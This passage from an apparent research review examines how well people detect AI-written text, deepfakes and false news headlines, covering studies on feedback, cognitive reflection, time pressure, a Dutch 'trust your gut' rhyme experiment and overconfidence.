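Blanket distrust cannot explain this gain. Every pair contained exactly one AI text, so a person who became more suspicious of everything would have gained nothing. For choices between two items, the standard conversion to discrimination is

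$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{share correct})$$

which gives a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. That is a real improvement, but still a long way from reliable detection.

Some people without feedback were consistently wrong. They seem to have noticed a real difference between the texts but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and they had nothing to correct them. Nobody in the feedback group was consistently wrong, presumably because they soon abandoned such strategies. People without feedback were right less than half the time when they chose the highest confidence rating. With feedback, high confidence was a much better sign that an answer was right.

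It isn't clear why feedback worked here and not for Jakesch and colleagues. The texts, languages and AI models all differed. Showing texts in pairs may also make the task easier, since Milička and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did better when comparing two texts side by side. In everyday life people usually see one text at a time, so 65% probably overstates how well they would do. The experiment also used a single AI model and a single session, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts or carries over to other models.

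### Some people can already do it

The strongest evidence for human skill comes from a very small group. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge 300 English nonfiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing or editing, and their majority vote misclassified only one article. The researchers gave them no training and never told them which answers were wrong.

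Four other freelancers, who did not use language models or used them only for other things, judged the first 60 articles. They correctly flagged 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. On the same articles, the five frequent users flagged an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. Yet average confidence was similar, at 4.03 out of 5 for the four other freelancers and 4.39 for the frequent users.

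In the Czech experiment, by contrast, people who used AI more often did no better. The type of use may explain the difference. People who edit AI drafts for a living read a lot of text they know came from AI and compare it closely with what a human would write. This gives them the long practice with correct labels that Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day provides much less of this practice. The freelancers also read whole articles, whereas the Czech passages were about 100 words long. This explanation is tentative because it is based on five experts in one study.

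Whether their skill counts as gut feeling is also debatable. The freelancers had to highlight the passages that revealed a text's origin and write a paragraph explaining each verdict. They mentioned vocabulary in about half of their explanations, and many also discussed sentence structure, quotations that sounded made up or a lack of originality. That is closer to analytic thinking than to sudden unease, although they may have found the passages through quick recognition.

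### Do these results hold for newer models?

The oldest results are limited evidence about current AI text, because Jakesch and colleagues tested models from before ChatGPT became widespread, when hardly anyone had practice with AI text. But the freelancers did far better with stronger models than Jakesch's participants did with weaker ones, so practice seems to matter at least as much as the model's age.

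The newest model that Russell and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1-pro, from December 2024. For newer models, the best evidence is about how well machines, rather than people, detect AI text. Desai and colleagues asked leading AI models to judge 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

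AI text therefore still contains usable cues as of December 2026, at least in English, but people may not be able to learn them. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms do especially well with weak cues, because they detect them more easily than people do and apply them consistently. A pattern that Gemini detects may be too faint for a human reader. Mixed authorship also makes AI prose harder to identify. When AI had written up or polished a human's ideas, even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model overall on a smaller sample, identified the prose as AI-written only 81% of the time.

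### Learned cues expire

One of the five expert freelancers shows how a good intuition can fail. This person caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro. They had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same person caught none of its articles. The other four still caught at least 86% of these articles, so the group's majority vote remained correct, but an ordinary reader judging alone doesn't have that safeguard.

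In Hogarth's terms, the person had learned in one setting and was judging in another, with no way to notice the change. Each fake the person missed seemed to confirm that a human had written the article.

Cues for spotting AI images have also become less reliable. The fact-checker who trusted a picture because the hand had five fingers had learned a cue that used to work. GIJN lists other cues that have weakened, including garbled writing on protest signs, misaligned ears and painted-on teeth. It warns that a journalist trained in the methods of 2023 may be more dangerous than one who admits to being unsure.

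The same guide now tells reporters to be suspicious when people look too perfect for the situation, such as a disaster victim with immaculate hair. This advice may well be useful for a while. But some real people have immaculate hair, and an image generator could add a few stray strands.

GIJN also recommends gut feeling as a fast first check. Its example is a picture of a shark in a flooded street during Hurricane Florence, which social media users correctly doubted. A reverse image search showed that someone had inserted the shark. According to the guide, people have reported such sharks in many hurricanes over more than a decade, and one report turned out to be true, so someone who distrusted every report would have been wrong about that one.

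In March 2026, the consumer group Which? (2026) showed a representative sample of 514 British adults three videos each from a set of two deepfakes and two genuine clips. It found that 30% labelled all three correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. If all the videos were equally hard, this would mean that people judged each one correctly about 67% of the time. Four videos are too few to say much about deepfakes in general, and Which? does not report whether people mostly missed fakes or doubted real clips.

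The researchers recognized the most convincing fake, an advert in the name of the pharmacy chain Boots, mainly because it did not come from the company's verified page. This may be the more useful finding, since checks outside the item itself should still work as video generators improve.

### Fluent and repeated statements feel true

Intuition can also mislead people about whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. Statements that are easy to read and understand tend to feel truer than awkward ones. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In both cases, they mistake the ease of processing a statement for evidence that it is true.

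Trusting a claim because it sounds familiar or is clearly explained is often reasonable. People probably repeat true statements more often than any particular false one, and someone who knows a subject can usually explain it clearly. Clarity is a weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot, because its wrong answers can be as fluent as its correct ones. Fluency then makes people more likely to accept both, without helping them tell which are correct.

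Kahneman and Klein also warn that redundant and flimsy evidence makes people overconfident. If several websites copy the same chatbot error, a reader may feel that several sources agree. Asking the chatbot again is only a partial check. The answer may change, as it did with Adam Kalai's birthday, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

The Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues offers some evidence on readability, although it tested judgments of authorship, not truth. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in roughly 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Among people without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read. Among those who received feedback, the odds were only about three times higher, so they partly unlearned the assumption within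 a single session.

### Do people sense AI errors without knowing it?

People may register an AI mistake before they can say what is wrong. If so, their attention might reveal it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested this idea with 51 students who had learned to sort abstract line drawings into two types. The students saw two drawings with a supposed AI classification, which could be right or wrong for each drawing. They knew the researchers had made up the classifications. The drawings flickered one after the other, and the students said which had flickered first, then judged whether each classification was correct.

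The researchers used the flicker answers to estimate attentional capacity, which is roughly how quickly a person processes what is on the screen. Capacity was about 112 items per second when both classifications were correct and 106 when both were wrong. This is weak evidence that AI errors reduced capacity, perhaps by placing an extra demand on the students. The plausible range for the difference of 6 items per second runs from −2.1 to 14, which includes no difference.

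Students whose capacity fell more were no better at judging the classifications (the correlation was 0.04). When one classification was right and the other wrong, students divided their attention evenly between the two drawings. Some trials also let them postpone a judgment and see the drawing again later, a sensible response to a vague doubt, but only 12 students ever did so.

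## Do people who think intuitively believe more false claims?

On average, people who tend to go with the first answer that comes to mind believe more false claims, at least when the claims are news headlines. They are also somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Most of the evidence concerns American political news, where readers rarely get the quick feedback that builds sound intuition, and only a little of it involves AI. Much of it also comes from surveys, which compare people who already think differently, and only experiments that change how people think can show that intuition itself causes the mistakes.

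### The cognitive reflection test

Researchers usually measure how much people rely on intuition with the cognitive reflection test (CRT), a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

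Most people think of 10 cents first. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so a person who says 10 cents has probably not stopped to check. The test is an imperfect measure of analytic thinking, because being comfortable with numbers also helps. Many researchers therefore add word puzzles, such as asking what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. (The answer is second.)

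### "Lazy, not biased"

*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) is the best-known paper on reflection and fake news. Its 3,446 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first of two studies, 802 people rated the accuracy of 15 real and 15 fake headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. One fake headline claimed that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night. In the second study, 2,644 people rated 24 headlines.

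People with higher CRT scores were better at separating real headlines from fake ones. The correlation was modest, at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.27 means about 59% of people with above-average CRT scores are also above average at judging headlines, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation shrank only slightly when Pennycook and Rand allowed for age, gender, education and conservatism, and it held when they left out headlines people had seen before.

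Pennycook and Rand used accuracy ratings, which can make a stricter rater look like a better judge. In *A light reanalysis*, Tom Stafford calculated d′ for each participant from their raw data. This measures how well someone tells true stories from false ones, separately from how strict they are, and it also rose with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Even the least reflective participants did better than chance on average, including on stories that went against their politics.

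The results for sharing were different. In the second study, Trump supporters with higher CRT scores were less willing to share headlines that favored Democrats, whether the headlines were fake (a correlation of −0.19) or real (−0.20). Reflective people seem to have been more cautious about posting political news in general.

Pennycook and Rand also found that, for individual headlines, reflective people were less likely than others to believe those that seemed implausible and more likely to believe those that seemed plausible. Judging by plausibility worked well because most of the fake headlines were far-fetched. It may work less well on a chatbot's mistakes, which usually sound reasonable. With no other information, reflective readers might even be more willing than other readers to believe them.

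### Reflection mostly improves discrimination

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough summary of this research. The researchers pooled the raw data from 31 American studies, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments of headlines. Overall, people were right 68% of the time. The researchers then estimated how each factor was related to discrimination and to response bias.

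| Factor | Discrimination | Leaning toward "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | 0.10 (unclear) | 0.29 |
| Extra effect of political fit at higher CRT scores | 0.04 (unclear) | 0.16 |

("Unclear" means that the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero. In the last column, a positive number means a greater readiness to answer "true", which is the opposite of the sign of c used earlier.)

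Of the measures in the table, CRT scores had the strongest link with the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Reflective people were also somewhat more likely to answer "false", but this difference was much smaller, so blanket distrust explains little of their advantage. Surprisingly, people with more years of education were not clearly better at telling the headlines apart, and they were slightly more likely to believe both true and false ones.

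These results are limited because nearly all of the studies used equal numbers of true and false headlines, and the analysis left out political independents. Sultan and colleagues also say it is unclear what the CRT measures. High scorers may put in more effort, or they may know more or notice better cues, such as the name of a trustworthy source.

Later studies have found the same link in other groups. *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection* (2025) found it in adolescents as well as adults. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) tested 634 people at Chilean universities on 32 headlines about COVID-19. CRT scores correlated with d′ (0.18) but hardly at all with response bias (−0.02).

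The Chilean study also measured "naïve skepticism", a habit of rejecting claims without weighing the evidence. People who were naïvely skeptical of science, or of the government and official press, had lower d′ (correlations of about −0.25) and believed more of the false headlines. This is some evidence against advising people to doubt everything, though the subject matter of the headlines may partly explain the result. One false headline said that COVID-19 vaccines may cause infertility, a claim that might appeal to people who distrust official science.

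### People who say they trust their gut

The CRT measures how people respond to puzzles, but researchers can also ask people how they decide what is true. Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, developed a scale called "faith in intuition for facts", with items such as "I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not". Their second scale, "need for evidence", includes "A hunch needs to be confirmed with data". Their samples of American adults were nationally representative.

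In a survey of 630 people, those with more faith in intuition were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Apollo moon landings were staged, while those with more need for evidence were less likely to. The researchers also measured how strongly people believe that politics determines what counts as a fact. The usual predictors, such as education and religious fundamentalism, accounted for 22% of the variation in conspiracy belief. Adding all three beliefs raised this to 42%.

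A second survey covered climate change, vaccines and autism, Muslims' views on violence, and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. On all four topics, people who scored higher on need for evidence held more accurate beliefs, with standardized effects between 0.16 and 0.21. Faith in intuition had a detectable effect only on Iraq, where people with more of it held less accurate beliefs (−0.10). That effect became uncertain when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship.

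The two surveys may have produced different results partly because their questions had different formats. All seven conspiracy statements were unwarranted, so anyone who tends to agree with statements in general would appear to believe in conspiracies. For the four issues, people had to place themselves between a true statement and a false one, so a tendency to agree would not affect their scores. Faith in intuition mattered much less on this fairer test. The safest conclusion from Garrett and Weeks is that people who want evidence tend to hold accurate beliefs. They found less evidence that people who trust their gut tend to hold inaccurate ones, apart from conspiracy theories.

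### What happens when people have to rush?

In the main experiment of *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), participants first had seven seconds to say whether a political headline was accurate, while also remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. They then saw the headline again and gave a final answer, with no time limit and no dots to remember. A separate group answered only once and took as long as they liked.

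After reflecting, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. An earlier test with 623 people and nonpolitical headlines had the same result.

With the non-political headlines, people who had to answer quickly first were still worse at judging them after reconsidering than people who had taken their time from the start. Bago and colleagues found a similar effect for headlines that went against people's politics, but not for headlines that suited them. So double-checking may not fully undo a gut reaction that someone has already committed to.

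*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) used a time limit instead of a memory task. The 760 participants judged true and false headlines, half of them with a six-second limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Rushed participants made more mistakes on both kinds of headline, but their response bias hardly changed, meaning they did not become more trusting or suspicious overall.

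The loss is small partly because the limit was mild. In a pilot study, people with no deadline typically took 6.9 seconds anyway.

Both experiments also suggest that reflective people do better partly because their first impressions are better, perhaps because they know more, and not only because they stop and think. In the six-second experiment, higher CRT scores went with better discrimination about as strongly under time pressure as without it. Bago and colleagues found that high scorers were better even on their rushed first answers, although their advantage grew when they could reconsider.

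A different kind of distraction had no visible effect in Chile. Puebla and colleagues had people hold a five-digit number in mind while judging half of the headlines. Average d′ was 2.76 with the number and 2.78 without it. The headlines were probably too easy for us to learn much from this, since people believed only about 9% of the false ones. The task also didn't limit how long people could take, and they took longer when holding a number in mind.

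### Telling people to use emotion or reason

Everyday advice changes what people try to do, not how much time they have. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports four experiments, with 3,884 participants in total, that came closer to this situation by giving people instructions. One group read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and that they should judge the headlines by emotion rather than reason. Another group read the reverse. In three of the experiments, a control group got neither message.

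People then rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Fake headlines averaged 2.20 in the control group and 2.32 in the emotion group. The difference is only 0.12 points, which Martel and colleagues describe as a 10% increase in belief because they measure from the bottom of the scale. Ratings of real headlines were nearly the same in both groups. The gap between real and fake headlines was 1.21 points in the emotion group, 1.31 in the control group and 1.32 in the reason group.

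Telling people to use reason therefore had almost no effect. One likely explanation is that people thought they were already using it. On a five-point scale, the control group rated their own use of reason at 3.90, compared with 4.14 for people told to use it.

The harm from the emotion instruction is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The overall test for a difference in discernment between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). The combined results of the three experiments on Mechanical Turk were clearer. The fourth experiment found no effect, and it used Lucid, a survey platform whose users more closely resemble the American public. This may be because the Lucid participants followed the instructions less closely, but the public might ignore such advice too. The instruction was also heavy-handed, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers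 expected.

Emotion is also only part of what people mean by a gut feeling. A nurse can sense that a dose is wrong without being angry or excited. Someone who judges a headline "by emotion" may just be saying how much they like it.

### Can reflection serve partisan loyalty?

Some researchers, most prominently the legal scholar Dan Kahan, argue that people often engage in motivated reasoning, meaning they look for excuses to believe what suits their side. On this view, people who are good at reflection are also good at finding those excuses. Kahan and others have found that more analytic people are more politically divided over climate change and gun control.

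The same doesn't seem to be true of fake news. Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people were less likely to believe fake news that flattered their own party. In their larger study, the correlation between CRT scores and belief in such stories was −0.20 for Clinton supporters and −0.14 for Trump supporters. The experiment by Bago and colleagues also suggests this, because extra thinking time made people more accurate without widening the gap between headlines that suited their politics and headlines that didn't.

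Pennycook and Rand also found that people were better at telling real headlines from fake when the headlines suited their politics. They took this as evidence against motivated reasoning, but this argument is less convincing. People can discriminate well among friendly headlines and still show myside bias by holding them to a lower standard. The pooled data show this pattern, since political fit clearly affected how readily people said "true" but had no clear effect on how well they told real from fake.

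The last row of the table also gives the rival view some support, since people with higher CRT scores were somewhat more influenced by whether a claim fit their politics. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and some large studies have not found it. Reflective people can be better judges of truth overall and also slightly more partisan in what they accept.

Researchers still disagree. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review, lists two studies that support Pennycook and Rand and one that found the opposite. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* mentions two reanalyses of Pennycook and Rand's data, which concluded that the pair had underestimated the role of partisanship. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a recent review, concludes that myside bias predicts who believes false claims better than cognitive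 reflection does. If so, encouraging people to think harder will help least when they care strongly about the subject.

### Slower answers about AI-generated news

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) study this question with AI-generated text in *Interrupting the Chain*. They collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people, who read short news pieces and said whether a human or a machine had written each one and whether it was real or fake. The machine-written pieces came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2. The researchers split the judgments at the median response time, 34 seconds.

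| Judgment | Correct at 34 seconds or less | Correct after 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human or machine? | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Real or fake? | 67.3% | 74.1% |

A median split cannot show that slowing down made anyone more accurate, because the researchers did not assign people to answer quickly or slowly. Careful readers may take longer and also know more about the news. A careless reader who had to wait another 20 seconds might still give the same wrong answer.

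The pieces may also differ, since a longer one takes more time to read and may contain more clues. Tiredness could also produce the pattern. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over a person's first ten answers to 60.9% over answers 21 to 30. If people also sped up as they got bored, many of the fast answers would come from tired people. Since one person could contribute many judgments, a few slow and skilled participants may account for part of the difference.

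The paper's breakdown by AI model covers 2,355 judgments, which suggests that machines wrote nearly everything people saw. If so, someone who became more suspicious the longer they looked would score better on the origin question without being any better at telling machine writing from human writing.

Loth and colleagues call the result descriptive and exploratory. The six-second experiment is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to hurry. It found a difference of 3.1 percentage points in judging what was true, less than half of the 6.8 points here. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but we would expect a smaller effect if part of the 6.8 points reflects the kind of people who answered slowly rather than the effect of answering slowly.

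### Intuitive thinkers and intuitive advice

There is good evidence that intuitive thinkers do worse, at least for American news headlines. Much less of this evidence bears on whether advice to use intuition makes people worse. People with low CRT scores may do badly because they know less about politics, and telling them to reflect would not give them that knowledge. People with high scores have better first impressions, so telling them to trust those impressions might do little harm.

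The time-pressure experiments show that hurrying causes mistakes, but a person who reads "trust your instincts" in a bank leaflet has no time limit. They might take the advice as permission to decide at once, or they might notice a doubt they would otherwise have ignored and call the bank. The emotion experiments tested an instruction, but it told people to set reason aside, which Take Five does not do. Researchers have to give the advice to some people and not to others to find out what it does.

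## What happens when people are told to trust their gut?

In June 2024, Dutch researchers Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin tested almost exactly this advice (*Rhyme or reason*, 2026). They taught one group a rhyme, "Voelt het raar? Dan is het niet waar!", which means "Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!" This group then judged news posts slightly better than people who had no lesson. Two days later, they did no better than people who had read ordinary checking tips. It is unclear whether the rhyme helped people tell true posts from false ones or only made them more suspicious.

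The lesson was a few short paragraphs long. It explained that nobody would find it odd if Geert Wilders, an anti-Islam politician, attacked Islam, but it would feel odd coming from Ahmed Aboutaleb, the Muslim mayor of Rotterdam. A climate scientist who denied climate change would feel odd too. It told readers to trust themselves and assured them they could feel whether something was true.

A second group read three conventional tips: check the source, look for facts and figures, and ask whether the claimed causes lead to the claimed effects. A control group read an article about a Formula 1 driver's contract. Everyone then rated the same seven Facebook-style posts on a scale from "certainly not correct" to "certainly correct". Participants earned a full point even if they chose "probably" in the right direction, but no points for "I am not sure".

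### The theory behind the lesson

Dobber and colleagues thought existing media literacy lessons were too demanding; one they reviewed recommended ten different behaviors. They based their own lesson on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975 to explain why warnings about a danger change some people's behavior but not others'.

As the overview *Protection Motivation Theory* explains, Rogers first proposed that three beliefs multiply together:

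$$\text{motivation} \;\propto\; \text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{response efficacy}$$

Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works. If any of the three is zero, the person has no motivation to act. For example, a smoker who thinks lung cancer is both terrible and likely will still have no reason to quit if they believe quitting makes no difference.

In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can carry out the action), the drawbacks of acting, and the rewards of not acting, and researchers began to test each factor separately. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 student smokers essays that varied in how dangerous they made smoking sound and how easy they made quitting sound. Self-efficacy was the strongest predictor of what people intended to do.

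The theory has a fairly good record in health. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* pooled 65 studies with about 30,000 people and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. Results in computer security are less consistent. For instance, self-efficacy helped predict whether people intended to back up their data, but not whether they intended to install anti-spyware software.

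The Dutch lesson included all four main beliefs. It told readers that everyone sometimes falls for fake news (probability), that people who do so base their views on wrong information (severity), that people who use the rhyme can recognize fake news (response efficacy), and that readers already know enough to use it (self-efficacy).

However, the theory is about whether people will follow advice, not whether the advice is any good. Quitting smoking does protect people from cancer, but the Dutch lesson told readers that the rhyme worked before anyone had tested it.

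### A small advantage that did not last

| Group | Average score out of 7 | Average score two days later, with new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gut rule | 4.77 | 4.07 |
| Checking tips | 4.43 | 4.02 |
| No lesson | 4.40 | Not tested |

People taught the gut rule scored an average of 0.37 points higher than people given no lesson, or about one extra correct answer for every three people. The evidence for even this small effect is borderline. The direct comparison with the control group gave p = 0.034, and the comparison with the tips gave p = 0.061. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a benefit. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, so neither would meet the usual cutoff of 0.05.

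Dobber and colleagues report 504 participants after exclusions, but their main statistics cover only 441, and they do not explain the difference. The analysis may have left out people who did not complete the second survey. Only the two lesson groups were invited to that survey, so the losses would all have come from those groups. The people who remained in them might have been more careful than the control group to begin with.

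By the second survey, the gut rule group no longer scored higher than the tips group. Both groups also scored lower than the control group had two days earlier, but the second survey used different posts, which may have been harder, and the researchers could not afford to retest the control group. The lower scores therefore do not show that the lessons did harm.

The gut rule did not clearly make people feel more capable. Average self-efficacy was 4.31 out of 7 with the gut rule, 4.20 with the tips and 4.10 with no lesson, but these differences could be due to chance. People rated the gut rule and the tips as equally useful. Their confidence in their answers was 2.10 on a three-point scale with the gut rule and 2.01 with no lesson, which is not a reliable difference. If the gut rule did work, there is little evidence that it worked the way the theory predicts.

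This is also not strong evidence that gut feeling works better than checking. The posts had no clear sources, so a tip about checking the source was of little use to readers. The gut lesson also included encouragement, but the tips did not. A fairer comparison would have added the same encouragement to the tips and used posts that gave people something to check.

### Better detection or more suspicion?

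Four of the first seven posts were false, so a person who answered "not correct" every time would have scored 4, not far below the averages. Five of the second seven were false, so the same person would have scored 5, almost a full point above either group's average.

Dobber and colleagues report only the combined score for true and false posts, so readers can't calculate discrimination (d′) or response bias. The invented figures below, which ignore "not sure" answers, show how much the combined score could hide.

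| Invented group | True posts accepted | False posts rejected | Score out of 7 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 83% | 48% | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Gut rule, if it only makes people more suspicious | 55% | 78% | 4.8 | 0.90 |
| Gut rule, if it makes people better judges | 87% | 54% | 4.8 | 1.23 |

The two invented gut rule groups have the same score, but the suspicious group rejects a third of the true posts it would otherwise have accepted. If nine out of ten posts were true, which is more realistic for news, its accuracy would fall from about 80% to 57%. This is an extreme case, and a real effect of the rhyme could easily be a mixture of the two.

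A much smaller change could also explain the result. Suppose the rhyme led some people to answer "probably not correct" instead of "not sure", regardless of the post. They would be right four times out of seven, whereas "not sure" always scores zero. The average person would need to change only about 0.65 of an answer to gain 0.37 points. That would also raise the average confidence score by about 0.09, the same as the difference between the gut rule group and the control group. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with people becoming more willing to commit to an answer without becoming better judges.

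Most people probably don't need to be more suspicious. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* found that people are already better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. It concluded that there is more room to improve people's acceptance of true news.

### True but odd, false but plausible

The rule fails when a true post sounds odd. One true post in the second survey reported that a company owned by Elon Musk had implanted a chip in a human head. That sounds like science fiction, and a reader who followed the rhyme would have rejected it. A true post in the first survey reported that Musk opposed a ban on TikTok, a competitor of his own social network. Many people would find that odd too.

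Other posts were false but easy to believe. One warned that Dutch tap water contains fluoride and that research links too much fluoride to lower IQ. Another claimed that one Google search uses as much energy as lighting a lamp for an hour. A reader who knows little about either subject has no particular reason to feel uneasy.

The rule works for a post like the one recommending a lump of butter in coffee for weight loss and sharper thinking, because the post is both false and odd. But people disagree about what is odd. Someone who has heard of the butter trend may find that post ordinary, and the true story about brain implants may seem absurd to a reader who has never heard of them.

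One true post was also confusing because its English translation gave two different figures for pay at McDonald's in Denmark. The headline gave 20 euros an hour, while the text below gave 16.80 euros for the average employee. A careful reader who noticed the mismatch and doubted the post would have lost a point.

The examples in the lesson have a similar weakness, because they teach people to distrust a statement that is out of character for the speaker. But news outlets often report a statement because it is surprising, and a climate scientist who changed their mind would make the news. Dobber and colleagues recognize that people's sense of what is odd will reflect their biases, and suggest adding the word "probably" to the rhyme. This would help by leaving people room to change their minds.

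### News posts are not AI answers

The experiment tested short news posts, and its results may not carry over to AI claims. Deepfakes are the closest match. Dobber and colleagues based the rule partly on earlier research in which people found deepfakes less believable when the person in the video said something out of character. The rhyme might therefore help people spot a fake video of a politician announcing something bizarre. It would be less useful against a cloned voice making an ordinary request, and it could lead people to dismiss a genuine recording of a politician saying something shocking.

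The result is even less informative about chatbot answers, because a chatbot's mistakes often don't feel odd, and a correct answer can easily surprise someone who is asking because they don't know the subject. A follow-up experiment could mix surprising correct answers with plausible wrong ones and score the two kinds separately.

### Overconfidence in judging news

Telling people to trust themselves may do harm, because most people already think they are good at spotting fake news. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) analyzed two representative American surveys with 8,285 respondents in total. People rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, then rated their own ability relative to other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100. About 90% thought they were above average, and three in four rated themselves too highly.

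These self-ratings were barely related to how well people had done, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.10. The worst-performing quarter placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and the best-performing quarter at about the 74th. Overconfident people were more likely to visit websites known for false news and more willing to like or share false stories.

The evidence that confidence makes people gullible is weaker. Lyons and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting a person's actual rank from the rank they gave themselves. If everyone gave themselves a 69, the worst judges would score as the most overconfident, even though they were no more confident than anyone else. Part of the link between overconfidence and bad judgment therefore exists because judging badly raises a person's overconfidence score.

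The researchers checked this by separating how good people thought they were from how good they actually were. People who rated themselves highly for their level of ability were still more willing to share false stories, but they were no longer clearly worse at choosing real stories over false ones. The surveys also can't show whether the high self-ratings came first, since reading a lot of false news could give people an inflated view of their judgment.

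*News Finds Me as the illusion of competence* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that Americans who expect important news to reach them even if they don't look for it were more overconfident, but this was because they were worse at judging headlines.

Not everyone is overconfident. In *The Ability to Distill the Truth*, Assenza and Cardaci (2022) asked 2,413 Americans to judge 20 headlines and estimate their own scores. People were right 62% of the time. Among those who misjudged their scores, about as many guessed too low as too high. This result may differ from those of the earlier surveys because people estimated their own scores instead of comparing themselves with others. "Trust yourself" could be good advice for people who guess too low and bad advice for those who guess too high, but the people running a public campaign have no way to tell them apart.

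Telling people how they did can correct both mistakes. After ten headlines, Assenza and Cardaci told a randomly chosen half of the participants their scores. These participants then estimated their next score about 10% more accurately on average. Those who became more pessimistic about their ability also chose to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on insurance against harm from misinformation. This suggests that people become more cautious when they learn their limits, although imaginary spending is weak evidence of what they would really do.

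Practice on many fake examples could make people overconfident. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 Americans. People who saw more false headlines were no better at telling true from false, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

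### When feeling sure is informative

There are also arguments for building confidence. *Perceptions of Health Misinformation on Social Media* cites evidence that people who can tell true from false, and are confident about it, are harder to mislead. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* suggests that people who believe in their ability may examine information more carefully, though it calls itself an initial test of the idea.

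People's confidence in themselves is different from their confidence in a particular answer. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same 503 people. To measure people's confidence in themselves, they asked them to identify what was in six very blurry pictures and estimate how many they had got right. The task was so hard that these estimates were unrelated to people's real scores. People then judged 20 headlines and rated how sure they were of each answer.

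People with high general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But when people felt surer than usual about a particular headline, they were more likely to be right. A second study of 498 people found the same pattern for particular headlines, but general confidence no longer made a clear difference. Banerjee and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce overconfidence could backfire if they also lead people to ignore useful changes in how sure they feel from one headline to the next.

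An earlier study supports them. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) had 500 Americans judge 140 headlines and rate their confidence in every answer. The researchers measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to the best they could have done given their ability. A score of 1 is ideal, and the average was 0.86. Even the least accurate people had a good sense of which answers might be wrong. The headlines were fairly easy, though, and people got about 80% right.

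Confidence was much less useful when the task was harder. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024) chose ambiguous news items about ecology, democracy and social justice. The 258 French students who judged them were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, and their confidence explained just 0.12% of the variation in whether they were right.

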